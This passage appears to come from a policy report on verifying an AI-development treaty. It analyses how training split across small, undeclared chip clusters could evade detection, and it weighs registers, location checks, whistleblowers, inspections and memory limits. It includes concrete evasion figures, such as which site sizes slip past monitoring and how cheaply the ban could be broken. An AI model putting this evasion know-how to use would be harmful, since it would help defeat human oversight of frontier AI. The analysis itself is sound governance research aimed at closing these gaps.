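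Delaying the treaty would make the problem larger. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the same 1 percent would provide about 2.5 times as much hidden computing power after a one-year delay.

Once a treaty is in force, making chips secretly would be harder than buying them secretly. Few factories can make advanced chips, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's main domestic source, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. These are small shares of a very large total, so inspectors would still have to watch Huawei's factories.

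### What better algorithms do for a hidden network

A hidden stock of chips would stop growing if governments tracked all new chips. But the models it could train would keep improving, because researchers find ways to get the same result with less compute.

Rahman's largest network shows how much this matters. After the correction for model size, it is worth 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. Epoch AI's comparison with the 10-gigawatt run implies that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26:

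5 × 10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 24

The network is 24 times too small to match Grok 4 with the same methods. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of r each year, better methods close that gap in

t = ln 24 ÷ ln r

where t is the time in years. The result depends almost entirely on r.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to close a 24-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.8 years |
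| 3-fold | 2.9 years |
| 60-fold | 9 months |

Barnett cites published estimates that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Rahman uses threefold for the present and assumes 1.5-fold under a treaty that restricts AI research.

If the gap closed, the hidden network could train a model as good as Grok 4. Lawful developers would still be ahead, because they would be using the same improvements on much larger clusters. But if a treaty halted frontier training, their models would stop improving in this way, and the hidden network would get closer to them every year.

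The difference between three years and eight also matters because chips wear out. Epoch AI expects AI hardware to last several years, although experts disagree about exactly how long. With threefold yearly progress, the network could match Grok 4 while most of its chips still worked. With 1.5-fold progress, many chips would fail before it did, and the owner could not easily replace them without buying tracked ones.

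Slowing research could therefore protect a treaty about as much as finding more chips would. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and inspectors might not be allowed into a military laboratory. The approach would also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

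Better algorithms would make even a single small cluster more dangerous. Running for two years, 16 H100s can perform about 8 × 10^23 operations with 8-bit numbers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for three years, that many operations would achieve as much as 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP does with today's methods. The cluster would stay below both of the MIRI draft's limits unless the treaty's technical body lowered them.

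It is harder to say how far a hidden network would trail the newest models, because public estimates of the compute behind 2026 frontier models are lacking. Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If frontier runs grew another fivefold in the year after Grok 4, the largest would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The gap would then be about 120-fold, and closing it would take 4.4 years if progress were threefold a year, or nearly 12 years if it were 1.5-fold.

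The hardware for such growth exists. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. But companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run experiments, so a data centre's size is not a reliable measure of how much compute went into one model.

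## Whether a network of small sites would be detected

A developer with enough undeclared chips would still have to keep them secret until training finished, which could take up to two years in Rahman's scenario. Governments have good ways of finding large data centres, but most of these methods already fail at sites much larger than 16 H100s.

### Satellites, heat and power records

Data centres differ from other large buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest facility satellites can reliably detect is about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

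A site of 16 chips is far below that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. In proportion, 16 of them would need:

16 × 6,000 kilowatts ÷ 5,000 ≈ 19 kilowatts

This is about as much electricity as 18 homes use, and many small businesses use more. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so a thermal camera would reveal no more than the electricity meter.

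Power records will also become less useful for finding larger sites. According to the same report, the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could run on about 10 megawatts in five years.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks for governments: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips at unmonitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, so inspectors have more buildings to consider. These sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Public information is incomplete even for large data centres. Epoch AI's catalogue of the biggest facilities accounts for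 only 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a search would mostly turn up sites unrelated to the treaty. Some of those sites would run classified government networks, which few states would open to foreign inspectors.

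### How Rahman rates the alternatives

Rahman rated six other measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
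| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not the result of trials or measurements, and they assume that a government has already introduced each measure. Limits on internet speed rate highly against private groups because slow connections would make a network much more expensive. But Rahman thinks no government could enforce them, because there are too many broadband customers to check and slowing everyone's connection would be politically unacceptable.

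Each measure gets the same rating for networks of every size, even though the smallest network Rahman simulated has two sites and the largest has thousands.

### Internet traffic and rented chips

Kryś and colleagues see some promise in monitoring internet traffic. The amount of data a group of chips exchanges, and the addresses it exchanges data with, might reveal that the chips are part of a larger training run. Each cloud company sees only its own part of the network, so the companies would have to share what they know.

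Rahman considers traffic monitoring almost useless. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see how much data a site sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. Low-communication training needs less capacity than the average American household connection provides, so the amount of traffic would not be unusual either. Rahman thinks more research is needed, but expects violators to keep the advantage.

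Much of this disagreement comes from considering different situations. Kryś and colleagues discuss rented chips, whose owners know which customers are using them. Rahman discusses privately owned chips in unknown buildings, which an observer would have to pick out among all internet users. Traffic records could therefore be useful for finding training on rented chips but nearly worthless for finding it on privately owned ones.

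Compute structuring is easiest to investigate when the chips are rented. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a cloud provider can fairly easily recognise a training run split among its own data centres, but that several providers would have trouble combining their data to recognise a run split among them. It also argues that a customer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, let alone use them all unnoticed.

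That argument is good for frontier models but weak for a low treaty limit. About 146 H100s at one site could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A run split among ten providers would need about 15 chips at each, or somewhat more because splitting wastes some compute.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies share information to identify customers who buy computing power from several of them. Each company would also have to recognise a single customer using several accounts, and government investigators could make spot checks. The drawback is that more people would know about ordinary customers' business.

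Sharing records helps only if each company knows what its chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Energy use can help companies identify training. For the same amount of text, training uses more energy than answering questions because the chips also have to work backwards from the errors.

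Under the MIRI draft, cloud companies' chips would be at declared sites, where inspectors could make such measurements themselves.

### Registering and tracking chips

A chip register would list each advanced AI chip with its owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal. New chips would be tracked from the factory, which would involve only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If tracking works, no new chips can reach hidden sites, so governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

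A register is especially useful against distributed training, Rahman argues, because a network needs extra chips. The burden on honest owners is mostly paperwork.

Inspectors could not visit millions of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that they check random samples to see whether chips are where their owners say they are. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors would need to check about

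n = 3 ÷ f

chips, where f is the share of registered chips that are missing. Suppose the register held 31 million H100s, roughly the computing power that manufacturers had sold by mid-2026. If someone had diverted the 75,000 chips in Rahman's largest network, 1,200 checks would be enough. If someone had diverted only the 32 chips in the smallest one, inspectors would have to check nearly 3 million.

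Sampling also cannot find chips that were never on the register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 78 percent of advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million chips to China and 3.4 million to small companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner, and smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. A register would become more complete as these older chips wore out.

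### Chips that report their location or need a licence

Chips could help inspectors by showing where they are. In a proposal by Brass and Aarne that Rahman discusses, trusted servers around the world send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the time it takes to reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

The distance d from server to chip is at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time from question to answer. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

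A chip location check usually gives a region, not a street address. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this protects honest owners' privacy. It also means the check could reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to a building across town. Rahman's expectation that authorities could use the results of such checks to track down individual nodes therefore seems too optimistic. The system would give a clearer warning if many chips stopped replying at once.

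Offline licensing would go further. A chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which its owner would have to renew regularly with the authorities. An undeclared chip would stop working when its licence ran out. But a foreign government or international body that controlled the licences could also use them to shut down lawful work. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which inspectors would see every licence request but could not refuse one.

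Another proposal, called "fixed set", would allow fast communication only within approved groups of chips. Rahman writes that this would block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on. But DiLoCo was designed to work without fast communication, and Ansari cites a warning that such restrictions are "increasingly questionable" now that large training runs can manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Covenant-72B shows how strict the limit would have to be. Its nodes exchanged updates about every 21 minutes and sent 896 bits for each block of 4,096 parameters:

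72.7 × 10^9 ÷ 4,096 × 896 ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 bits per update

1.6 × 10^10 ÷ (21 × 60 seconds) ≈ 13 million bits per second

On average, each node needed to upload only 13 megabits per second, less than a quarter of what the average American connection can handle. A limit on the fast links inside data centres would not affect such a network.

Existing chips lack these features, and Rahman says that owners cannot add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Today's chips will therefore stay outside the system for as long as they work. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times as much computing power as those chips provide.

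New chips might not be secure enough either. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. They also cite Intel, which counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technology. A state trying to break a treaty would have a far larger budget than those researchers, and physical possession of the chips.

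### People who might report the network

Whistleblower programmes reward people who report violations and protect them from retaliation. The American programme for securities violations pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and Rahman credits it with recovering billions of dollars. A bill to create a similar programme for violations of chip export controls, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, had passed the US Senate when Rahman wrote. Such a programme needs no new hardware and costs law-abiding developers almost nothing.

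MIRI argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that no one could be sure the technicians would keep quiet. But the largest network in Rahman's results has fewer than 5,000 nodes, and two nodes are enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of sites matters. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting the network, the chance that at least one of them does is

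1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes one potential informer per site and compares two values of p.

| Sites | If each person has a 1% chance of reporting | If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 34 | 29% | 3% |
| 101 | 64% | 10% |
| 625 | 99.8% | 46% |
| 4,706 | Almost 100% | 99% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true value of p, people influence one another, and one technician might look after several sites. But for any plausible p, the argument is much stronger for thousands of sites than for two. A developer who wanted to reach 10^24 FLOP in six months would need about ten sites, and the chance of a report would be only about 10 percent even with the higher value of p.

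A small run also needs fewer researchers, which leaves fewer potential informers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The technical work on a two-site network might take a handful of people. Baker and colleagues expect AI to automate some of the work engineers now do, which would reduce the number of potential informers in larger projects too.

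Whistleblower programmes are least useful against states, because one country's rewards and protections rarely reach people inside another country's secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview AI staff, so that a government cannot easily silence them. That could work at declared sites, but a government would not let inspectors interview staff at a site it denied having.

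Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker agencies would have to trust what stronger agencies told them. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would have good reason to expose the other's violations.

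### Following the money

Investigators could also look for purchases that do not fit a buyer's declared business. Rahman compares this to the way banks and police detect split payments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes also monitoring purchases of data centre equipment other than chips.

Rahman does not rate this method separately but thinks it would easily expose a large private buyer in a market economy. That is plausible for the 625-site network, which uses $441 million of hardware. But the two-site network costs $1.6 million, and anyone could own either of its two clusters without declaring it, so neither purchase would look suspicious by itself.

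Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger measures, because a violator can falsify documents. Audits also take up legitimate buyers' time, though investigators could limit this by examining only large purchases. Audits would be much less useful against a state, since governments already keep parts of their military and intelligence budgets secret.

### Challenge inspections and the New START record

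A challenge inspection gives a suspected violator little time to prepare. Because a system such as Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training after losing some of its sites, Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

Baker and colleagues consider inspections a supplementary way of finding hidden clusters and warn that decentralised training makes inspections less effective. Inspectors could not search every building that uses 19 kilowatts, so they would need a tip, an intelligence report or a discrepancy in the chip register to know where to go. The burden on innocent people would be small if this evidence were reliable, and much greater if inspectors often visited the wrong buildings.

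Rahman cites nuclear inspections as a precedent and says the United States and Russia carried them out 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. These inspections took place under New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The record is less encouraging than Rahman's figure suggests. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the treaty provided for 18 short-notice inspections a year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each side carried out all 18 in the first year.

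The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In August 2022 Russia turned back an American inspection team, and in February 2023 it formally suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges. The United States called the refusal of inspections a violation, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States barred Russian inspectors in return in June 2023.

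New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Regular inspections had lasted about nine years and ended well before the treaty did.

New START is also a poor precedent for finding hidden sites. Its inspectors visited military bases and storage facilities to check information that the two governments had already exchanged. In an AI treaty, the closest equivalent would be inspecting declared data centres.

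The nuclear treaty offers a better model for tracking chips. Every missile had its own identifying mark, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory. But each side could have at most 700 missiles and bombers in service, while a chip register would have to cover many millions of chips.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification so that a violator who defeats one may still be caught by another. Three use technology:

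1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Separate devices record the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs of activity.

The other three rely on people:

4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies collect information.

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully. The first three are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until research advances a great deal. The last three could start sooner, but their reliability is uncertain.

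This plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that scale partly to avoid intruding on small owners. They argue that whistleblowers and chip tracking could expose a project of that size even if it were spread over small clusters, which supports Rahman's view of large networks. But a network of 32 chips is far too small for the plan to cover.

The technical layers are also better at monitoring known chips than at finding unknown ones. For hidden sites, they depend on inspectors tracking chips from the factory or on chips that block prohibited work. Both methods have the gaps already described for older chips.

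Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, including the MIRI draft, the six-layer plan and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues. Seven include a register of chip locations, six include satellites and six include challenge inspections. Harack and colleagues' report includes all three, along with tracking chip production, protecting whistleblowers and interviewing people. None of the eight includes an estimate of how small a site can be before the proposed measures stop working, so the overlap among the proposals is weak evidence that inspectors could find a site with 16 chips.

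### Checking that declared sites are not helping

A shared training run could also include chips at declared sites. Inspectors might know where these chips are without knowing that some are training part of a prohibited model, so monitoring has to cover how the chips are used as well as their location.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of the work done by every chip. Inspectors check the record, partly by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust, and then calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

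Inspectors could detect a shared run by repeating a site's training steps, even if the site reported the right amount of computation. At each outer step, a replica's parameters change because of data processed at other sites. If the operator had declared the run as independent, inspectors who repeated the steps before and after an exchange would get different parameters from those in the record.

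Sensors would provide a separate check. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for chips that use more power than their declared work needs, or for declared work that takes suspiciously long. But such measurements are not exact. Suppose inspectors at a site with 10,000 H100s could not account for 5 percent of the computation. At about 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, the unexplained part could amount to:

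500 × 6.8 × 10^19 × 100 days ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than three times the MIRI limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 1.5 percent if the run lasted 100 days, and to within 0.4 percent if it lasted a year.

Inspectors would also have to add up results across sites, as they would for a run split among large company data centres. A hundred such sites, each hiding 1 percent of its work, could together contribute as much computation as 10,000 H100s, although splitting the run would waste some of it. Baker and colleagues recommend setting the limit for each check below the level that would count as a violation, because small violations can add up.

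Inspectors can enforce limits on communication more easily at sites where they have access to the equipment than at unknown sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers but not the updates needed for training. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code, so trade secrets would be safer. After Covenant-72B, however, the outside link would have to be slower than many home connections.

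Inspectors must also check that a declared site contains no undeclared chips. They could count the chips in the server rooms and compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, starting during construction. Scher and colleagues also propose that operators keep AI chips apart from most other chips. They admit that moving equipment might be more trouble for some operators than accepting inspections of a mixed data centre.

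Full monitoring could require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, then under the MIRI draft the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is by far the most reliable measure available at a declared site, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

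## How treaty definitions and limits could be rewritten

Inspectors can act only against what a treaty's text forbids. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared site with 16 H100s is legal unless it works with other sites or trains a prohibited model. The definition of a cluster therefore determines whether the sites in a split training run violate the treaty, and what an inspector would have to prove.

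### What turns separate chips into one cluster

Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and able to perform 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to implement the order. The rule's definition, as quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, raises the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and omits the single-data-centre requirement. Rahman gives 300 for both the order and the rule, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) confirms that the order's figure was 100.

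| Text | Size of cluster | What joins chips into a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 operations per second | Being in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second |
| Proposed US rule (2024) | Above 10^20 operations per second | Data centre links above 300 gigabits per second |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second | Being in one place, or links above 25 gigabits per second, or joint work |
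| MIRI draft as amended (2026) | The same, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | The same |

Neither American text would have counted a network of small sites as a cluster. Performing 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision takes about 100,000 H100s, and Rahman's largest network has about 75,000. Its sites also communicate at 100 megabits per second, 1/3,000 of the speed in the proposed rule's definition. The order's threshold for training runs applied wherever the chips were, but its cluster definition would not have helped officials find an unreported run split across several sites.

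The MIRI draft has a much lower limit and counts chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no internet connection outside a data centre is that fast. The link in Core Automation's two-site run carried exactly 25 gigabits per second, so it would not have met the bandwidth test.

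The speed test also needs clearer wording. The draft counts the total bandwidth between all the machines, and 250 ordinary connections of 100 megabits per second add up to 25 gigabits per second. Under a literal reading, 250 unrelated offices could count as one cluster, which the drafters cannot have intended.

The joint-work test has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so it already forbids distributed training on undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues' draft also bars owners of small clusters from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring, and governments from breaking up a large cluster to avoid declaring it.

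The difficulty is proving a violation. An inspector who visits a building can count chips and measure the speed of the cables, but whether sites are working together depends on what the chips are doing and on what is happening at other sites that the inspector may never have seen. Rahman notes that even after finding one site, the authorities might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run.

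The joint-work test is also very broad. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home was about 150 times as fast as 16 H100s, and its members' graphics processors were performing a workload together. Read literally, the test would have required all of those members to move their machines to declared sites. A test that covered only joint training of a model would avoid this, though joint training would be no easier to prove than other joint work.

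Negotiators could instead shift the burden of proof. The draft already does this for motive, since it assumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond its limits is aiming for superintelligence. A similar clause could presume that small clusters are working together if they have the same owner and regularly exchange data, unless the owner shows otherwise. Inspectors would need less evidence, but an innocent company with several offices might have to open its records to clear itself.

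### Counting memory as well as speed

In April 2026, MIRI announced an amendment based on Rahman's research. A cluster now also exceeds the limit if its AI chips have a combined memory of more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Before this change, an owner could fit a much larger model on an undeclared site by choosing slow chips with a lot of memory.

Memory limits the size of a model because a site has to store several numbers for every parameter while it trains. Rahman's figures for H100s imply about 14 bytes per parameter:

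1,280 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 14 bytes ≈ 91 × 10^9 parameters

A site with 50 A100s is about as fast as one with 16 H100s but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 240 billion parameters. The amendment would allow only 16 of those A100s. The table applies both limits to several chips in Rahman's study.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their combined memory | Most chips under both limits |
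|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 GB | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 GB | 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 |

A developer who kept to the memory limit would have two poor choices. One is to train a smaller model on far more text than is ideal for its size. In Rahman's simulations of a run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at a single site, a 160-billion-parameter model is worth 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP after the correction for model size, and a 91-billion-parameter model in a network with faster connections is worth only 4.5 × 10^24. The other is to split a larger model between sites, which adds traffic and requires more sites.

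Rahman estimates that the amendment would force a violator to use about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50 percent. In an earlier announcement, MIRI gave the same fivefold increase but wrote that the cost "nearly doubles". The difference may arise because MIRI was referring to frontier-scale models in general. Rahman's figure is later and more specific, so it is probably the better guide.

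The extra sites matter more than the extra money. The 34-site network for 10^25 FLOP would grow to 170 sites, while its cost would rise from $31 million to about $46 million. A developer who could afford the first network could probably afford the second. But if each site had one potential informer with a 1 percent chance of reporting the network, the chance that at least one would report it would rise from 29 to 82 percent.

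The simulations support Rahman's claim that the amendment makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible, rather than MIRI's stronger claim that it "closes the distributed training loophole". Three of the seven networks in Rahman's cost table use 16 H100s per site, which gives each site exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and so does not exceed the limit. These three are the two largest networks and the cheapest, which has two sites and breaks MIRI's ban for $1.6 million.

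That network would gain little from more memory anyway. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is:

√(10^24 ÷ 120) ≈ 91 × 10^9 parameters

This happens to be the largest model that fits within the memory limit. The limit therefore makes larger violations harder but does almost nothing to stop a run just above the ban's threshold.

Rahman writes that the burden on legitimate users would be small because research workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 gigabytes fall well below the limit. But Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the recommended limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The recommended limit would also affect owners of clusters between those two sizes.

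The wording could also cover people it was not meant for. Rahman exempts companies that render film and animation, because their graphics cards use a cheaper type of memory than AI chips do. But the amended draft refers to "accelerator memory" without specifying the type. If that included ordinary graphics cards, a studio with 54 cards of 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. Naming high-bandwidth memory, as MIRI's announcement does, would make the exemption clear, but it would also exempt networks of consumer cards like the one that trained Pluralis-8B.

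Writing about export controls, Kryś and colleagues suggest also paying attention to how quickly chips can read their memory and to the equipment that connects chips within a node. Rules based on these would limit how well each site works and would not depend on slow internet connections to prevent joint training.

### Whether 16 chips is too strict or too generous

Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but many universities and small companies do. Newer chips put more of them over the limit, since a single server like those in Covenant-72B's smallest nodes already exceeds it.

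One commenter on MIRI's proposal thought 16 was too low. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the commenter assumed that each H100 would sustain half of 10^15 operations per second:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years

The commenter argued that a treaty could leave larger clusters alone, since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, 64 H100s would take about 50 years to train such a model.

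MIRI's drafters replied that the two sides were assuming different bans. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and H100s can train about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the ban in:

10^24 ÷ (64 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about six months

The commenter also allowed little for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a tenfold reduction takes only about two years.

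The reply is convincing if 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for the ban. The drafters chose it out of caution, and governments that were less worried or wanted more from AI might choose a higher one. By the reasoning behind the 16-chip limit, a treaty that banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP could leave clusters of up to 1,600 H100s unmonitored, since one such cluster would also need two years to reach the threshold.

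Even if one cluster just below the chip limit would need two years to reach the training limit, a few clusters working together could reach it sooner. This is true at any scale, so a treaty needs a large gap between the training compute one undeclared cluster can supply and the amount it prohibits. Limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100s leave no such gap. If the treaty raised the training limit to 10^26 FLOP and kept the 16-chip limit, a violator would need at least 100 sites for two years, and many more to match the quality of a single-site run. Inspectors would be much more likely to find a violation, but developers could lawfully train much more capable models.

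Lowering the cluster limit would widen the gap without allowing larger models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that a limit of 16 is twice the one the book describes as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

That change would help only modestly, because a violator would need about four sites instead of two to exceed 10^24 FLOP in two years. If the memory limit were also halved, the largest model that fits on one site would have about 45 billion parameters. A run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP would train that model on four times the ideal amount of text. In Rahman's simulations, training on even seven times the ideal amount reduces the run's value by only about three-eighths.

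Many more legitimate users would have to register, and inspectors would have to look for even smaller clusters. A standard server holds eight H100s, so any laboratory with two such servers in the same building would exceed the new limit.

Scher and colleagues point out that, as algorithms improve, the limit would also have to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given capability. That compute currently falls by a factor of three each year, at which rate a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would become about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Even at the 1.5-fold annual rate that Rahman assumes under a treaty, the limit would have to halve in less than two years. If it kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

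The draft does let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limit immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Either government could therefore use its veto to protect its own companies, or its own secret project, from a lower limit.

### Adding up everything one owner has

Another approach could follow the rules against splitting bank deposits, which the term "compute structuring" recalls. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they count several transactions by the same person on the same day as one. Deliberately splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime even if the money is legal.

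A treaty could apply the same idea by requiring anyone who owns or controls more than 16 H100-equivalents in total to declare them, wherever they are. If one owner held both sites of the two-site network that exceeds MIRI's ban, failing to declare them would itself be a violation. Inspectors could detect this by comparing purchases with declarations, without having to prove that the sites communicated or what they were computing. This would do more than the memory limit to prevent small violations, where proof of joint work is hardest to get.

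The burden would fall mainly on organisations with chips in many places. A university might have twenty departments with one eight-chip server each, for a total of 160 chips, although no department comes close to the limit. Moving all those servers to a declared site would demand a lot of the university. A lighter rule could let them stay where they are if the university reported them and accepted occasional checks.

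A rule based on ownership would have to count companies under common control as one owner, as competition law often does. It still would not cover a decentralised run whose contributors were independent, such as the one that trained Pluralis-8B. A rule based on purpose would cover those contributors, but it would bring back the problem of proving what the chips were doing. A treaty could combine the two by requiring declarations based on ownership and prohibiting joint training regardless of who owns the chips.

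The comparison with banks has another weakness. Banks have a legal duty to report their customers, and cash has to pass through them, whereas a chip passes through a seller once and may then run for years without anyone outside the building knowing. Sellers would have to do much of the reporting for chips. The MIRI draft requires only "reasonable efforts" from governments to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in the expectation that few loose chips will remain once the large clusters are registered. It mentions a register of all such chips and sales as a stricter alternative, and an ownership rule would probably need one. Neither rule would have much effect against a government that hid its own chips.

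### Requiring cloud companies to share customer records

Cloud companies are closer to banks, because they control the hardware their customers use. A treaty could legally require them to combine their records, so that investigators could see when one customer was renting chips from several providers.

The main difficulty is where the duty should begin. To catch small shares of a run, it would have to apply far below the size of a frontier project. If it began at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, it would cover anyone who used 15 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed for ten days:

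15 × 6.8 × 10^19 × 10 ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

A threshold that low would include many ordinary research and business customers, and competitors might learn something about their plans from the reports. Having cloud companies report only to a government office, instead of to each other, would reduce that risk. Customers who use providers in several countries would still be a problem, because American and Chinese authorities would each be reluctant to let the other see their companies' customers.

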